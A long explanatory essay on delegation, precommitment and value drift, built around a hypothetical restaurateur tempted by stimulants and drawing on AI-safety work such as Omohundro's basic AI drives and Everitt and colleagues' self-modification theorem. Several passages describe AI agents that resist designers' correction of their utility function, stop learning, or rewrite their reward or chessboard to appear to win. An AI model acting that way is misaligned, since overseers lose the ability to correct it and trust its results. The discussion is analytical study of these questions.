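In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice may open it or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob gets to learn one of the amounts that is not in the box. If he wanted the same thing as Alice, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values each amount either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box or leaves it shut against her interests. Her average falls to 1.92. Bob's information would raise her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should choose for herself.

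In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in reach. She has access to three boxes, and he has access to those and two more, both of which contain only gains. She averages 0.67 and he averages 1.90. Greater reach can also do harm, because it may give a delegate access to much worse options.

These comparisons use plain averages of money. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, and in another example they recommend that Alice pay Bob $50 to choose for her. His information raises her average result by at most about $23, so she should refuse if she cares only about money.

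### Dana's promise to stop

Suppose Dana promises herself, before opening, that she will close the restaurant once losses reach 60,000. If they do, she will have six months of accounts to help her decide whether to keep the promise, but she will also have been taking stimulants for six months.

Suppose three in ten restaurants in that position recover and win back 50,000, while the others lose a further 60,000. If Dana keeps her promise, she neither gains nor loses anything more. If she decides again with sound judgement, and can correctly identify 80 per cent of each kind of restaurant, she gains 3,600 on average. But if the stimulants lead her to carry on nine times in ten whatever the accounts show, she loses 24,300 on average. With these invented figures, she should keep the promise if the chance of her judgement being impaired is above about 13 per cent.

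Her reach may also have changed by then. If she can borrow more against the house, wrongly carrying on could cost her 140,000 instead of 60,000. Deciding afresh would then lose her 7,600 on average even with sound judgement, because 80 per cent accuracy is not good enough for a mistake of that size. A change in her reach could also help her, for example if the landlord offered to halve the rent. She can allow for this by writing down now what would justify carrying on, such as a signed rent reduction together with three months of rising takings, and by leaving feelings of confidence off the list. Her values may also have changed. If she has come to care mainly about keeping the restaurant open, she would be a poor delegate even if she read the accounts perfectly.

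Her promise can be stricter about raising the limit than about stopping early. She should feel free to stop when losses reach 40,000, because stimulants and attachment to the restaurant are unlikely to explain a wish to stop, whereas both could explain a wish to raise the limit to 90,000.

Dana's earlier judgement is not always better than her later one, though. If she chose 60,000 on the same night as the plan, she has the same reason to doubt that figure as the plan. She should choose a figure again after several ordinary nights' sleep, before she signs the lease or takes the first stimulant, and keep the lower one if they differ.

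## Plans that change what the planner wants

After six months of stimulants, Dana might read the accounts correctly, see that she will probably lose the house, and carry on because she no longer minds. Her beliefs would be accurate, but she would be judging the plan by values that the plan had given her. Before she starts, she has to decide whether her current values or her later ones should count.

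### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every advanced AI system would protect its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A system has to judge any change to this function by the function it already has. Because it would pursue different outcomes after the change, it can usually expect results that its current function rates lower. Value preservation is the tendency to protect one's present values for this reason.

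Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a robot that only wants to win at chess would resist being made to also care about checkers, because it would then play less chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a worse case, in which an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, and the agent then works against what it used to want.

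The usual human example is Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now regards as bad. Promising him that he would enjoy murdering people and never regret the pill would not change his mind.

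### Three ways to score a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, an agent chooses what to do and can also choose what it will want at the next step. It scores between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9, its total score can be at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10.

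The first agent scores each future step by the values it will have at that step. Its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome a 1, because it then expects the maximum total of 10 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues imagine such an agent playing chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function, and after that it has no reason to play well.

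The second agent scores the future by its present values but ignores how changing itself would affect its behaviour. It gives the same score to two plans that differ only in how they change it, so any small side benefit can decide between them, and it may damage itself by accident. The third agent also uses its present values, but it predicts how it would behave after the change. It would leave the chess bug alone because it foresees that using the bug would lead it to win fewer games.

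The theorem is that if the third agent starts with the best policy by its own values, every later version it chooses will also act as well as possible by those original values. A version that would do worse at the next step lowers the total value the agent expects now, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

Dana can score taking stimulants in these three ways. Suppose she rates each of the next ten years out of ten, using invented figures. Without stimulants, each year would get a 6. With them, the first year would get a 7, because she could work longer. After that she would neglect her health and family, and by her present values each year would get a 3. But by then she would care mainly about the restaurant and would give each of those years a 9.

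| How Dana scores the ten years | With stimulants | Without |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she will hold at the time | 88 | 60 |
| By her present values, assuming she will go on behaving as she does now | 70 | 60 |
| By her present values, predicting how she will have changed | 34 | 60 |

Only the last method implies that she should refuse. A person can easily use the second method without noticing, by picturing herself as she is today but with more time.

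### Where the argument fails

Gandhi refuses the pill only if he knows what it does. Everitt and colleagues likewise assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and they think an important next step is to drop this assumption. If Dana thinks of stimulants as strong coffee, she won't expect them to change her, so she will use the second method even though she would prefer the third.

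An agent can also have reason, by its present values, to change those values. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its values so that it promotes a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. He credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and lets its rivals know, which gives them a reason not to harm it. In each case the agent judges the change by its present values and accepts it because refusing would serve those values worse.

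More seriously, the third agent protects bad values as firmly as good ones. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because the values it would learn differ from its current ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

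People can be stuck in the same way. erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, applies the argument to Charlie, whose present values keep him depressed and would lead him to refuse a pill that could help. A commenter replies that it depends on what else Charlie values. He may care about not being deluded, but also about his family, who suffer from his depression. This reply works for most people, because they have many values and can use some to criticise others. It wouldn't help the miser if he cared only about money.

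The theorem also covers only changes to the agent's values or policy. The chess player might keep its utility function but rewrite the chessboard program so that it appears to win. Dana could likewise keep her values but stop opening letters from the bank.

### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent whose plan may be worse than the best one by up to a small amount ε, measured in discounted value at the start.

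Because the agent discounts the future, it can stay within this allowance while accepting a large loss far ahead. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start. The expected loss from step *t* onwards, measured at that step, can therefore be as large as

min(ε ÷ γ^(*t*−1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ)).

The second figure is everything the agent could have earned from then on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to 10 per cent of the maximum by step 23, and by step 45 the agent could lose everything. If γ is 0.99, an allowance of 1 per cent takes about 460 steps to grow to the maximum, so impatient agents can deteriorate much sooner. An agent that can't modify itself, and comes within ε of the best in every situation, never loses more than ε.

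Losses from errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but are slightly wrong about what is valuable, how the world works or how much the future should count. These agents never choose a change that looks bad according to their nearly correct knowledge, so being able to modify themselves doesn't make the worst case any worse. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 45. The loss can still be substantial. With the same γ, its upper limit is about 1.65 out of 10 when the agent's probabilities are off by one percentage point.

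The result depends on strong assumptions: the agent can change itself in any way at any time, its utility function neither rewards nor punishes such changes, and nobody can correct it. The formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do that badly. A person has much less power to rewrite herself, and usually has relatives who would object if she tried. But the limit applies to the average over all possible outcomes, so an agent could stay within it and still lose everything in some rare circumstance.

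How much the loss should worry Dana depends on why she discounts the future. If she really cares very little about her life in twenty years, a disaster then is a small loss by her own values. If she neglects those years only because they are hard to think about, the formula describes harm she would mind. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself, but they point out that its thinking about those errors would be just as imperfect.

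### One pill at a time

A planner can also lose her values without making this kind of error. In the online essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is hardly dangerous, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

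Suppose each pill lowers Gandhi's commitment to pacifism by one percentage point, and he is at first willing to go from 100 per cent down to 95 and no further. After five pills, he cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable with 90 per cent. If he is always willing to drop another five points, he eventually becomes a murderer. Each choice seemed acceptable to him when he made it, but the original Gandhi would have rejected the result. Value drift is a gradual change of this kind, which a person did not choose and would not have approved beforehand.

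Everitt's third agent would foresee taking the sixth pill. If Gandhi predicts that his later selves will keep accepting, taking the first pill amounts to taking them all, and he should refuse it. One reader of the essay recommends treating the whole series of pills as a single decision, and compares this to the warning that for an alcoholic there is no "just one drink". But then Gandhi gives up a million dollars, even though the first pill alone would have done him almost no harm.

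The essay's solution is a "Schelling fence", a dividing line that stands out enough for a person's earlier and later selves to keep to it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills, and then take five pills for $5 million. The penalty has to be large enough to stop the 95 per cent Gandhi he becomes, who would rather set a new fence at 90 per cent.

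The same essay describes someone who plans to stop an evening computer game at midnight. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, then another ten, and he keeps playing until sunrise. At each moment he gives strong preference to the next few minutes, even though no pill has changed him. He does better if he treats the midnight choice as one between stopping now and playing all night.

Dana might begin by taking stimulants only on Saturdays. She might then add Fridays, which are nearly as busy, and later any day when a cook is ill. Her standard of "secure enough for her family" could slip, and she might also come to care less about her family. "Only on busy days" is a poor limit, since she decides which days count as busy. Taking none at all is a much clearer rule, and she would have to choose it before the first Saturday.

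### A thousand small changes

Someone who checks every change carefully can still lose her values if she makes enough of them. Suppose each change has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving her values intact, and that failures are independent. The chance that her values survive 1,000 changes is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of keeping them, she would need each change to have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

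The result depends on the calculation's assumptions. If she notices and reverses nine failures in ten, her chance of keeping her values rises to about 90 per cent. It also rises if failures tend to occur together, for instance because they all follow from one mistaken idea about how her mind works, but then if one change fails, many others probably will too. A single failure might also matter very little, for example if it only slightly weakened her taste for gardening.

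Two AI researchers once argued on an online forum about whether the Löbian obstacle matters in practice for AI systems that rewrite themselves. One doubted it, remarking that people predict their own and others' behaviour fairly reliably, whether or not they prove anything. In reply, the other imagined a computer emulation of the doubter's brain trying to make itself vastly more intelligent, without losing its values, through billions of mostly small edits. He expected the emulation to end up with very different values, stop working, or realise how much confidence each edit required and abandon most of them. Formal proof was the only way he knew to get enough confidence in most of the edits. A 99 per cent chance of making a billion edits without a failure would require a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per edit.

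Another participant also objected to the comparison with everyday prediction. Errors there tend to average out because each affects one situation, while an error in editing how one makes decisions affects every later decision. The doubter thought the emulation was a poor way to describe the disagreement, and offered instead the example of a simple AI program that replaces the part of itself that chooses actions. Such a program can pick replacements that are easy to check, and he noted that similar checks already work on fairly complex software. Another comment gave the example of a program that replaces a slow list-sorting method with a faster one. It would be strange if no safety check could ever approve that change.

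Checks of this kind should work for sorting, because one can define a sorted list exactly and confirm that the new method produces one. It is much harder to say exactly what should stay the same when an edit affects what someone cares about. Formal proofs don't avoid this problem, since proving that an edit preserves Dana's values would require a complete description of them, which nobody has.

### Changes a person might welcome

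Most adults are glad they no longer have the values they held at fifteen, even though value preservation makes every change in values sound like damage. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices that change people in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but you can't know what it is like until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's preferences. She thinks having a first child is similar.

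If Paul is right, Dana can't fill in a table like the one above for such a choice, because she doesn't know what the years would be like or how she would come to rate them. Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover who you would become. Critics reply that you can learn a lot from what happened to people like you. Paul accepts that this is evidence, but worries that someone who simply follows the statistics is no longer deciding from her own point of view. That loss seems acceptable where ruin is possible. Someone could be sincerely curious about what addiction is like, but other people's experience would give her a good reason not to find out.

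A critic of the value-preservation argument imagines offering Gandhi a different pill, which would make him far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. If he always refuses such pills, he gives up the chance to find out he was wrong. The original argument doesn't settle this case, because it relies on Gandhi knowing the change would be bad by his present values.

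Agnes Callard describes a more gradual kind of change, which she calls aspiration. A student enrols in a music course because she wants to love classical music, although so far it mostly bores her. She knows she can't yet appreciate the best reasons for listening, so she relies on weaker ones, such as getting a good grade or pleasing a teacher. Callard argues that the student is acting rationally, because she is trying to acquire a value she already partly grasps.

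Like Everitt's first agent, the student hopes to be satisfied by values she doesn't have yet, but she differs from it because she wants to hear something she believes is in the music. She wouldn't accept a pill that made her equally delighted by the hum of a refrigerator. Even Everitt's third agent could take her course if it already valued learning to appreciate music.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person rate each option by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value it, and he leaves people considerable freedom over the weights. Suppose Dana counts only two selves, the present one and the one she would become. Her present self gives the stimulants 34 and her later self gives them 88. Both would give the ten years without stimulants 60. With equal weights, the stimulants score 61, one point more than going without. If her present self gets more than about 52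 per cent of the weight, going without scores higher.

Pettigrew's method of averaging across selves could favor taking a drug because it would make Dana's later self easy to please. The method has the same weakness as the first agent, unless Dana gives little weight to selves that a drug has made satisfied. She therefore needs some way to decide which later selves should count, and averaging can't provide it.

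The dispute is partly about what makes a life go well. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would give the philosopher Richard Arneson more well-being in exchange for his attachments to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. It concludes that he shouldn't take the pill if those attachments matter more to him than well-being itself, though according to the essay most utilitarians would probably disagree. The definition of ruin used here takes his present values as the standard, so anyone who accepts the utilitarian answer will think it counts some good changes as losses.

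### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit describes a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he ages. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the older man as someone else.

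He has good reason to distrust his older self. Comfort and property may well make him less generous, and neither affects whether the peasants need the land. But in those years he might also learn, for example, that moneylenders would soon take the land from the peasants and that a trust would protect them better. The promise blocks a change of mind based on such facts as firmly as one caused by comfort. He could have asked his wife to consent only if his older self showed her facts that his younger self would have accepted as a reason.

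That exception would still give priority to the younger man's values. A different nobleman might despise the peasants at twenty-five and sign a document to evict them all when he inherits. He too might expect to soften with age, and make his wife promise to ignore his later pleas. Most people would want this wife to break her promise. Both men bind themselves in the same way, so we judge the two cases differently because we approve of one man's ideals and not the other's.

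### Telling growth from corruption

Dana can't tell a good change from a bad one by whether she approves of it afterwards, because both may leave her satisfied. She can't rely entirely on her approval beforehand either, as the second nobleman shows. It helps to look at how the change would come about.

Dana can ask whether she would approve of the process now if she knew exactly how it worked, and whether it would lead her to different values if the facts were different. The music student would probably approve of the course, and if the music had nothing to offer, the student could still be bored at the end of term. Running a restaurant would teach Dana whether she likes feeding people, and she could find that she doesn't. The stimulants might make the work absorbing whether or not it was worth doing, because a drug can directly alter what a person values. If she knew that, she probably wouldn't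 approve. By these tests, running the restaurant might help her grow, but the stimulants would probably corrupt her judgement of it.

The two questions can have conflicting answers. Parents tend to love their child whatever the child is like, so the change doesn't depend much on the facts, yet many people who understand this still want to change in this way. A pill that lifted Charlie's depression would also work by chemistry rather than argument. In such cases Dana should give more weight to whether she approves of the process, provided that her approval rests on several of her values and not just the one that would benefit. Her wish to leave her office shouldn't be her only reason for approving of the stimulants.

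Dana can't use the test when she can't foresee the change well enough to approve or disapprove of it, as with Paul's vampires. The test can also give a wrong answer when the values she judges by are bad. The cruel nobleman would disapprove of any process that made him kinder, however much it taught him about the peasants' lives.

One could try to fix this by asking what a person would approve of after learning and thinking much more. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* supports the idea with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks have to give a powerful AI system its values. If they had noticed that people sometimes change their minds, they wouldn't have wanted to impose their current opinions on everyone who came after them. But thinking more also changes the thinker, and her conclusions could depend on where she starts and what she reads first. The philosopher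 Joe Carlsmith doubts the view that moral truth is whatever one would conclude on reflection, because such an inquiry seems too unconstrained. If nothing outside Dana's reflection can make its conclusion right or wrong, she can't use that conclusion to show that the reflection went well.

She can still decide about the restaurant. Two years of cooking might lead her to care more about food and less about money, and she may be unable to say tonight whether that would be an improvement. She could rent a kitchen at weekends for three months, without stimulants or a loan against the house, and see how it changes her. If she dislikes the person she is becoming, she will still have her job and enough of her present values to want to keep it.

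## What keeps ordinary thinking from running away

Dana's stimulants would change what she wants by acting directly on her brain. Her own thoughts might also change what she wants. She partly chooses what to think about, and she enjoys picturing a full dining room more than working out the loan. If each pleasant thought made her want to think it again, and wanting it made it more pleasant, she could end up caring about little else. Thinking alone rarely does this to anyone, partly because of how brains learn from reward.

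### Why learning from reward levels off

Suppose Dana tries a new café whose lunches are worth 10 to her, in invented units. She expects nothing the first time, so her prediction error, the gap between the reward that came and the reward she expected, is 10. In the standard model, she corrects her expectation by only a fraction of the error, called the learning rate:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation).

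With a learning rate of 0.2, the first lunch raises her expectation from 0 to 2. The next error is 8, and a fifth of that is 1.6, so her expectation rises to 3.6. It reaches 4.9 after the third lunch and 8.9 after the tenth, and it never passes 10. Each lunch is as good as the last but raises her expectation by less. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) uses this rule to estimate what monkeys expected on each trial of a task.

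The rule also lowers expectations. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* (2021) gives a version in which a learned response weakens when the reward stops coming. If the café's lunches became worthless, Dana's expectation would fall from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and to about 1 after ten bad lunches.

If thoughts follow the same rule, a pleasant thought that is never followed by reward loses its pull, while one that does give some pleasure keeps a pull in proportion to that pleasure. The pull could grow without limit only if the reward kept growing, or kept surprising her however often it came.

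An expectation can itself act as a reward. Animals learn to respond to a cue that predicts only another cue, if the second one predicts food. Temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, allows for this by counting the value of whatever comes next, with a discount for delay. A daydream that leads only to more of the same daydream can therefore partly sustain its own score. Suppose the discount is 10 per cent a step and Dana's daydream has a score of 10. It brings no reward, but it leads to more of the daydream, which counts as 9 after the discount. The error is only −1, and the score falls to 9.8. At that rate the daydream needs about 34 repetitions to lose half its score, compared with about three for the bad café. With no discount it would never lose any. Repetition alone can't make a daydream more appealing, but the appeal can last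 a long time.

### What the dopamine experiments establish

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the evidence back to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s. Kamin first trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome. He then added a second cue that came before the outcome just as reliably, but the rats didn't learn to respond to it. The outcome no longer surprised them, so there was no error to learn from.

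In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques closely resembles a prediction error. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons they recorded fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, fired no differently when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward didn't come. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so it has less room to signal a missing reward than an unexpected one. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) points out that researchers must therefore measure how long the pause in firing lasts as well as how deep it is.

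Later experiments showed that these neurons can cause learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's procedure but used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the redundant cue.

Dudhabhate and Costa think the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but that the field may soon heavily revise or abandon the standard theory. Dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original theory doesn't predict. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth. According to *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), dopamine is critical even for learning about events that involve no reward.

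These disputes matter less for Dana than they seem to, because any learner that corrects itself by a fraction of its error will level off, whichever chemical carries the error. The larger gap in the evidence is that most of these experiments measured responses to external cues and rewards, so applying the rule to daydreams and plans requires a further theory.

### Why the planner can't set its own scores

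In an experiment from the 1950s, rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. They pressed it for as long as 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. An AI safety researcher who studies the brain asks why everyone doesn't start doing the same thing by thinking within five minutes of birth, and never stop. If the part of the brain that plans could adjust the part that evaluates thoughts, it would learn to give every thought the highest possible score.

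He answers that the brain trains the planner and the evaluator with different signals. The planner, which is roughly the cortex, produces a thought such as "I'm going to eat that cake". The evaluator's learned part consists of hundreds or thousands of small predictors, each forecasting one thing that matters to the body, such as a sweet taste or tears. One forecasts how good the thought is overall. The evaluator's inborn part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, combines these forecasts with its own information about hunger, pain and taste, and sets the final score. If the score is high, the thought stays and can lead to action; otherwise the brain drops it and tries another.

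When Dana eats the cake, the inborn part registers the sugar and the predictors adjust. She can imagine cake whenever she likes, but that doesn't put sugar on her tongue, so the predictors learn to tell a plan to eat cake from an idle picture of one. Much of the time, though, the inborn part uses the learned forecast without correcting it, so a mistaken forecast survives until the body provides information of its own.

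The planner can still influence the evaluator indirectly. People can't usually cry at will, but some can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. Someone who hates an activity can sometimes learn to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments. The researcher claims only that the planner lacks direct control. He expects that an AI system able to edit its own evaluator could influence it more easily than a person can influence theirs.

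He uses the theory to explain why he has never wanted cocaine. He is confident it would give him intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him almost indifferent, because his predictors learn from felt experience and hardly at all from hearsay. People become addicted from using cocaine, not from reading about it. Dana may know that stimulants feel good without being drawn to them, but the first dose could change that.

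A critic thinks this protection is too fragile. The critic's example is an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a certain button. A dim agent would be just as pleased by a video of the button. A cleverer one would care about the real button, and one slightly cleverer still would notice the wire behind the button and want to send the reward signal down it directly. The critic suspects that people care about real things because of evolution, not because of learning within one lifetime.

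The researcher replies that no reward follows the video, so the video loses its appeal. He adds that understanding what the wire does won't by itself make the agent cut into it, because the agent judges that plan with its present evaluator, which favours the button. The chess player in Everitt and colleagues' theorem leaves its bug alone for a similar reason. But the researcher agrees that an agent that had tried the wire once would want it again. The two views are also closer than they look, because in his theory evolution supplies the inborn corrective signals.

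He says he is describing his own beliefs, not a consensus among neuroscientists. Prediction errors and inborn responses to hunger and pain are well established. He hypothesizes that the brain scores every thought in this way and that the planner has no direct control over the scoring. He infers this partly from introspection and partly from the need to explain why babies don't become addicted to their own thoughts. Some recordings fit the theory. At a fork in a maze, activity in a rat's hippocampus traces first one path and then the other. This suggests that rats consider plans in turn, but it doesn't show how they score them.

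The theory also predicts a weakness in ordinary thinking. What people see corrects what they believe, so nobody keeps opening an empty wallet hoping to find it full. But people choose where to look. When Dana tries to work out how the restaurant could succeed, the pleasant ending she has in mind makes the whole search pleasant, so she carries on. When she tries to work out how it could fail, the unpleasant ending makes her want to stop, which may be how she came to be vague about the loan repayments. Anxious people seem to do the opposite. A parent whose child is late home may keep imagining disasters, and the researcher thinks this happens because anxiety can seize attention whether or not a thought is appealing.

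### Satiation and bodily need

The inborn signals change with the state of the body. Someone who feels sick loses interest in eating cake, in planning to eat cake and even, slightly, in the idea of cake. Rats that have learned to dislike a cue for very salty water seek out that cue the first time they lack salt, before they have had a chance to learn that salt now tastes good. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when a particular reward loses its value to an animal, the dopamine response to it shrinks at once.

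Some researchers propose that reward is progress towards a desired bodily or mental state, measured across several needs. Suppose Dana is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of sleep. Eating can give her at most 3 units of reward, and another hour of planning the menu makes both shortages larger. The longer she neglects a need, the more rewarding it becomes to meet it, so no single pleasure can keep her occupied indefinitely.

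It is less obvious that people tire of daydreams, because daydreams don't fill a stomach. According to one theory of motivation, people can reward themselves at will, limited only by their appetite for the reward. A solitaire player could claim to have won at any time, but she remembers that cheating makes winning worthless, so she waits for a real win. If the theory is right, replaying her imaginary opening night every hour will make Dana tire of it, and she will enjoy it again when a real estate agent calls about premises.

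The rats at the lever showed that a strong enough reward can override bodily need. Even ordinary satiation may work badly where supply is unlimited. One biologist argues that evolution tuned human regulation for small satisfactions, and asks why people with plenty now constantly want more. Dana's stimulants would also weaken this restraint, because such drugs reduce appetite and sleepiness. She might plan menus until dawn without feeling the hunger and tiredness that would ordinarily stop her.

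### Values that oppose a new temptation

People also have other values that can lead them to resist a new pleasure. According to shard theory, reward forms these values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke, which makes the person more inclined to spend time with that friend.

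A supporter of the theory describes a man who loves mathematics, studies it every evening and knows little about drugs. Someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before studying. He enjoys himself but makes no progress. The reward makes him somewhat more inclined to take ketamine before studying, but he has also learned that it ruins an evening's work. Because his love of mathematics was already strong, he refuses the drug the next evening, even though the only reward he ever got from it reinforced taking it. He can refuse without reflecting on his values or foreseeing how they might drift.

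The protection depends on which of the two kinds of learning is faster. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.2, and his love of mathematics opposes the drug with a strength of 6. The drug's pull is 2 after one dose, 5.9 after four, and 6.7 after five. If he takes one dose each evening, he is safe if he notices the damage within the first four evenings, but in danger if he notices it only when he fails an exam in June.

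The example is a thought experiment. Its inventor suggested testing the idea by training an AI program to jump high in a game, then adding green potions that weaken its jumps but increase its total reward. He guessed that the program would try the potions and then avoid them, but he was not confident and thought the reward might lead it to keep drinking them. He had not run the experiment when a reader later asked about it.

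Dana's stimulants are a harder case than the ketamine. Ketamine defeats the man's strongest value on the first evening, while stimulants would at first help Dana work longer. That would serve both her ambition for the restaurant and her wish to leave the office. Her care for her health and her family might give her reason to object, but she would have little evidence of harm until the damage appeared months later. By then, the drug's pull might be close to its maximum.

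### How rewarding is thinking by itself?

Thinking may also be kept from running away by being only mildly enjoyable. In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published experiments in which people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think. In the best-known one, 55 students first tried several sensations, including a mild electric shock, and most said they would pay to avoid another shock. They then sat alone for 15 minutes and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts, with a button they could press to shock themselves. Twenty-five of them pressed it, 71 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women. Most did so once or twice, though one person did so 190 times. Wilson's team concluded that many people find their own thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer a shock.

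Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) re-examined the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 57 per cent never pressed the button, and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice in a quarter of an hour. On average the students rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. Fourteen of the 18 who shocked themselves gave some form of curiosity as a reason, and most of the 18 had been thinking about pleasant things such as friends and holidays. In seven of the earlier experiments, 190 people gave their thinking an average enjoyment rating of 5.2 on a nine-point scale whose midpoint meant "somewhat enjoyable".

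Wilson's team had also found that people enjoyed external activities more than thinking. Fox and colleagues point out that the participants had chosen these activities themselves, from a list that included films and video games. Thinking can be less enjoyable than a favourite film without being unpleasant. Fox and colleagues also cite nine other studies, with more than 4,300 participants, in which people on average found their wandering thoughts mildly pleasant.

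Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) say in their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, that they too had at first expected people to enjoy thinking. They were surprised that people didn't enjoy it very much, even with time to choose their topics beforehand.

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) investigated why people shock themselves when left to think, using four experiments with 254 people. In the first, 70 people could choose among buttons that gave a weak shock, a familiar one adjusted for each person to be slightly painful, a strong one or a random one. Of the 70, 62 shocked themselves, and most of those tried every kind, whereas someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking should have chosen the weakest. In another experiment, people shocked themselves even when they had help in thinking of pleasant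 things. Eder and colleagues conclude that curiosity explains the shocks better than a wish to escape from thought. Boredom may still have contributed, since people who gave themselves more shocks also tended to report more boredom.

The critics seem right that thinking isn't generally unpleasant, but it doesn't have to be for the restraint to work. If thinking is only somewhat enjoyable, and even a slightly painful shock can draw people away from it, daydreams will usually lose out to the outside world. But people vary widely around the average, and a few find their daydreams compelling enough to disrupt their lives. Thinking on instruction in a bare room may also be duller than thinking about a project one loves. Dana's plans for the restaurant have kept her awake until two in the morning, so thinking is evidently not a weak reward for her at present.

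### How stable people are over the years

If thinking often ran away, people's characters should change unpredictably over the years. Psychologists test this by giving the same people a personality questionnaire twice, years apart, and checking how closely their ranking the second time matches the first. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody's relative position had changed, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the first score didn't help predict the second.

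Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 such studies in 2000. For tests about seven years apart, the correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30, and to about 0.74 between 50 and 70. In 2022 Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined newer studies covering about 178,000 people. They also found that stability rises through early life, but with little further increase after about 25. On average, people also become emotionally steadier as they age. Fewer studies have tracked people's values, but these generally find moderate to high stability over several years.

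These correlations still allow for considerable change. Suppose one colleague scores higher than another on conscientiousness. If the correlation is 0.74 and scores follow a bell curve, the same colleague will score higher seven years later about 77 per cent of the time. Some of the reversals will come from errors in the questionnaire rather than changes in the colleagues.

Rare disasters also barely change such figures. If one person in 100 suffered a collapse that lowered their second score by three standard deviations, a correlation of 0.74 would fall only to about 0.71. The studies are good evidence that most people don't change beyond recognition, but they can't show that such change is very rare.

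### Who is missing from the evidence

People whose lives have collapsed are also less likely to fill in the second questionnaire. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of people come to ruin through their own thinking, and that they are a fifth as likely as everyone else to return the questionnaire. They would then make up only about 1 per cent of those who return it. Everyday testimony has the same bias. Most of the chefs who tell Dana that stimulants got them through their first year still have restaurants.

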